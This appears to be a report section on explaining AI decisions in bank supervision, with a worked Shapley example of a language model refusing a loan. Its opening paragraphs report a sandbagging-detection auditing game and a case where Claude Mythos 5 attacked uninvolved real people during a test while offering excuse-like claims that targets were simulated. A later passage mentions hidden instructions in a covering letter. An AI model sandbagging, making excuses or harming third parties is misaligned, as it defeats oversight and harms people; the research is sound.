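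Planted behaviours can also be hard to detect. In 2025, UK AISI ran an auditing game to test ten methods of detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, talking to the models without access to their internals was not enough to identify which were sandbagging. A model that fails on purpose gives wrong answers much like those of a model that can't do the task. Prompt attribution would also have difficulty telling the two apart.

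In natural cases, where nobody planted the behaviour, auditors know what the model did but not why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines one such case from July 2026. During a cybersecurity test at UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they might use. In simulated versions of the test, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so.

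A belief that the targets were simulated can't explain all of Mythos 5's attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Some of its reasoning about simulation may have been an excuse, so an auditor who relied on that reasoning could wrongly conclude that the model attacked only because the situation looked like a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

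## What bank supervisors ask of explanations

Supervisors expect banks to manage the risk that a statistical model is wrong or misused, which is called model risk management. To do this, bank staff need to be able to find out why a model gave a particular result. That is much harder when a language model reads a loan application and recommends refusing it, and supervisors have not decided what to require instead.

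### Where explanations come in

A bank's developers document a model's theory, assumptions and limitations. Validators who did not build it judge whether it is sound and suits its purpose. Once the model is in use, the bank monitors whether changing conditions have made it less reliable. Supervisors often expect senior managers to understand the model well enough to challenge it.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six such guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. It was published by the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) that works with supervisors. Only a couple of the guidelines mention explainability, but many imply it, since validators, for example, can't judge the logic of a model that nobody can describe.

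The guidelines also call for more checking of riskier models, and a model that nobody can explain is likely to be rated high-risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that explanations therefore matter most for the models that are hardest to explain.

### The end of SR 11-7

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the main US guidance, a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, on 17 April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance that day. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticize a bank for departing from it. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

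The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that it still covers other AI models. The guidance therefore applies when a bank scores loan applications with boosted trees, but not when it scores them with a language model. For generative and agentic AI, the agencies said only that existing governance practices should inform the controls, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*.

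The OCC also withdrew its 2021 handbook on model risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited it for one of the more specific expectations about explanations, that banks determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model is explainable enough for its particular use.

A later OCC framework for examiners (2026) partly fills the gap. It covers banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the US administration's term for AI, including in credit decisions. Its topics include risk tiers, human control, vendors, documentation and independent challenge. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks. Their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

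### Attributing a loan refusal

Suppose a bank gives a language model four fields from an application, three financial fields and a postcode, and runs it 100 times. The model recommends refusal in 90 runs. For a reference application that the bank considers sound, it recommends refusal in 10. The bank then tries all 16 combinations of the two applications' fields. It finds a refusal rate of 90 percent whenever at least two of the three financial fields come from the refused application, and 10 percent otherwise, regardless of the postcode.

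| Field | Refused application | Reference | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | £45,000 | 0.27 |
| Existing debt | £18,000 | £5,000 | 0.27 |
| Missed payment in the past year | Yes | No | 0.27 |
| Postcode | Area A | Area B | 0 |

The attribution shows that all three financial fields contributed to the refusal, relative to this reference. If the bank's letter to the applicant mentions only the missed payment, it is incomplete. The postcode result is also useful, but it covers only these two areas. With 100 runs per combination, a field with no effect would usually get a value within about 0.035 of zero by chance, so the bank can't rule out a small effect.

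The applicant can't work out from the Shapley values what to change. Even with a clean payment record, the other two fields would still have led to refusal in 90 percent of runs, so at least two fields have to improve. The bank should keep the 16 refusal rates as well as the four Shapley values, because only the refusal rates show this.

The attribution can't show whether refusal was the right decision either. That depends on whether the applicant would have repaid, which a bank that refuses the loan never finds out. An attribution of zero for the postcode also doesn't show that the model is fair, because incomes and debts may differ between groups. The bank would have to compare recommendations and repayments across many applicants.

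The attributions also depend on the choice of fields to vary. If the model reads a covering letter that stays in the prompt for all 16 combinations, the letter gets no credit of its own.

### Weaknesses of the method and of the model

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list several weaknesses of SHAP and similar techniques. The explanations may not match what the model did, may change drastically when the input changes slightly, and may not hold for other cases. There is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct, and a misleading explanation can look plausible.

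Instability in Shapley values sometimes comes from the model rather than the method. Suppose the model in the loan example counts debt against an applicant only if it exceeds £17,500. A second applicant owes £17,400 and is otherwise identical to the first. The model still recommends refusal in 90 percent of runs, but the Shapley value of debt drops from 0.27 to zero, and the values of income and the missed payment rise to 0.40 each.

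A £600 difference in debt has changed the explanation completely, yet both explanations are exact. They also reflect a real difference, because the second applicant could reverse the recommendation with a higher income alone and the first could not. A supervisor who required similar explanations for similar applicants would reject an accurate method here. A better test would be to repeat the calculation for the same application, because any variation would come from random outputs or from the method, such as its sampling of coalitions.

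Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write, about the accuracy of explanations, that nobody can conclusively attribute a deep neural network's output to combinations of its inputs. This is fair for a model that reads a long credit file, but too strong for one that reads a form with four fields, because a bank can run the model on every combination of them, as the Bank of England researchers did with three inflation rates.

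The lack of an accepted measure also matters less when the explanation makes a specific claim. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals may serve customers better, and give the example of someone who would have been offered a loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. For the two applicants in the earlier example, that statement is false for the first and true for the second. The bank can check this by changing the income and rerunning the model.

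Percentages are harder to test. The paper repeats an insurance example in which a premium was "influenced primarily by your driving history (40% impact)", followed by vehicle type and location. A similar explanation for the first loan applicant would assign a third of the impact to each financial field. It would leave out the reference application, and the applicant couldn't tell from it that improving one field alone would achieve nothing.

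### Models that the bank did not build

Banks generally can't afford to build their own language models, so they buy access to models whose training they know little about. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

The guidelines differ widely on models that banks buy from outside. The 2011 US guidance accepted that banks might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and observing the output. Japan's principles allow validation on the best available information. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that doesn't fully understand a third-party model must consider it unfit for purpose. Taken literally, that would rule out every current language model for any purpose.

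Attribution over the application's fields is a form of sensitivity analysis, so the bank only needs to be able to run the model. But if the vendor updates the model, the old attributions will describe a version no longer in use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a change to an AI model under existing rules. Whatever the definition, a bank could rerun a fixed set of test applications after every update.

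### Accepting safeguards instead of explanations

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose stricter explainability requirements for riskier uses. Loan refusals would rank high because the bank may have to justify them to customers. Banks could also use some complex models that fall short of the requirements, if the shortfall is limited and the model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, banks would adopt safeguards such as repeatability tests, closer monitoring, human oversight and automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions. For models that calculate regulatory capital, supervisors could limit the permitted uses or set a stricter minimum for the results.

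The performance condition would be hard to meet for loans. If the language model refuses people the bank's old scorecard would have accepted, the bank can't tell which was right unless it lends to some of them anyway. It could test the language model on past loans, but those cover only applicants the old scorecard approved.

The safeguards address only some faults. A repeatability test would reveal that one run in ten gives the first applicant a different recommendation, and taking the majority of five independent runs would reduce the rate to less than one in a hundred. But a model that refused everyone from one postcode would still pass the test. A circuit breaker might trip if refusals suddenly doubled, but a bias that had been there from the start wouldn't trip it. A loan officer might catch an odd refusal, though probably not a pattern spread over thousands of reasonable-looking ones.

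So a supervisor could reasonably excuse a bank from explaining how a language model works internally, since nobody can yet do so fully. The supervisor would have less reason to excuse the bank from testing which fields affect the model's loan recommendations, because the test above takes 1,600 short runs, and checking only the postcode takes far fewer.

### Michael Hsu's case for fixable decisions

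*AI Actionability Over Interpretability* (Hsu, 2025) proposes a different standard. Michael Hsu was acting comptroller of the OCC from 2021 to February 2025, and wrote the paper while SR 11-7 was still in force. In Hsu's view, banks need explanations of conventional models mainly to know what to fix when something goes wrong. Hsu argues that nobody can yet interpret language models well enough for that, so supervisors should instead expect banks to use these models in ways that let staff find and correct the cause of a bad decision.

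Hsu, in *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*, recommends three techniques, one of which is reading the model's written reasoning. If the loan model writes that it refused the applicant because of the missed payment, a reviewer can check whether the bank's policy supports that. But Hsu acknowledges that the reasoning may leave out factors that affected the decision, as it sometimes did in the tests with inserted hints. In the loan example, comparing the reasoning with the 16 refusal rates would show that the reasoning had omitted income and debt.

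The most developed of the three is to split a task into a fixed series of prompts whose outputs staff can check. Hsu's example is a money-laundering investigation in ten prompts, which summarize a transaction, check it against a list of warning signs, score the risk and eventually recommend whether to report it. For a loan, three successive prompts might extract the applicant's income and debts, compare them with the bank's lending rules, and make a recommendation.

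This can reveal errors that attribution misses. Suppose the model mistakes a monthly income of £2,500 for an annual one. Attribution would correctly assign much of the refusal to income, but wouldn't show that the model had misread the figure. A reviewer who read the first prompt's output would see the mistake at once.

Splitting the task also lets the bank control what the last step receives. If the third prompt contains only the results of the comparison with the lending rules, the postcode can't affect the recommendation unless it affected an earlier step. But one prompt in Hsu's example has the model list the five main drivers of its risk score "with weight percentages". These weights are only the model's description of how it reached the score, so the bank would still have to check them by changing the inputs.

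The third technique, agentic tracing, records the steps a system of AI agents took and the tools it used. It might show that an agent had searched the web for the applicant's name before recommending refusal. Hsu concedes that traces can be incomplete and that a series of prompts is vulnerable to instructions hidden in the material it processes. An applicant could hide such an instruction in a covering letter.

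More basically, the bank has to notice a bad decision before it can fix it. The bank will notice when a loan defaults, but a creditworthy applicant it refuses may borrow elsewhere without the bank learning of its mistake. Hsu's approach would therefore work better for refusals if the bank regularly reviewed a random sample of them, including those nobody had complained about.

### Project Noor

Supervisors may soon be able to run some of these tests themselves. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Noor* (2025) describes a prototype that would let them check the transparency, fairness and robustness of banks' AI models. The Hub's partners on the project are the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the FCA and the Saudi Central Bank. Banks would remain responsible for explaining their models, and the project does not aim to set definitive standards.

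The project has not published any results. In September 2026 Eddie Yue, the head of the Hong Kong authority, said that prototype testing would begin the following quarter and that a launch was planned for early 2027, according to a Hong Kong news report (李 2026, *金管局夥多國開發AI工具包 下季測試明年推出*). Banks as well as supervisors are to receive the toolkit, according to the news agency 香港中通社 (2026, *香港金管局參與開發AI工具包 料明年推出*).

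The BIS Innovation Hub says that explanation techniques make it easier to see which factors influenced a decision and how sensitive the decision is to change. For the first loan applicant, three fields influenced the refusal, but changing only one of them would not reverse it. The project's partners could test the prototype on a model built to follow that two-out-of-three rule, and see whether supervisors who didn't know the rule could work out both which fields influenced the refusal and that changing one would not reverse it.
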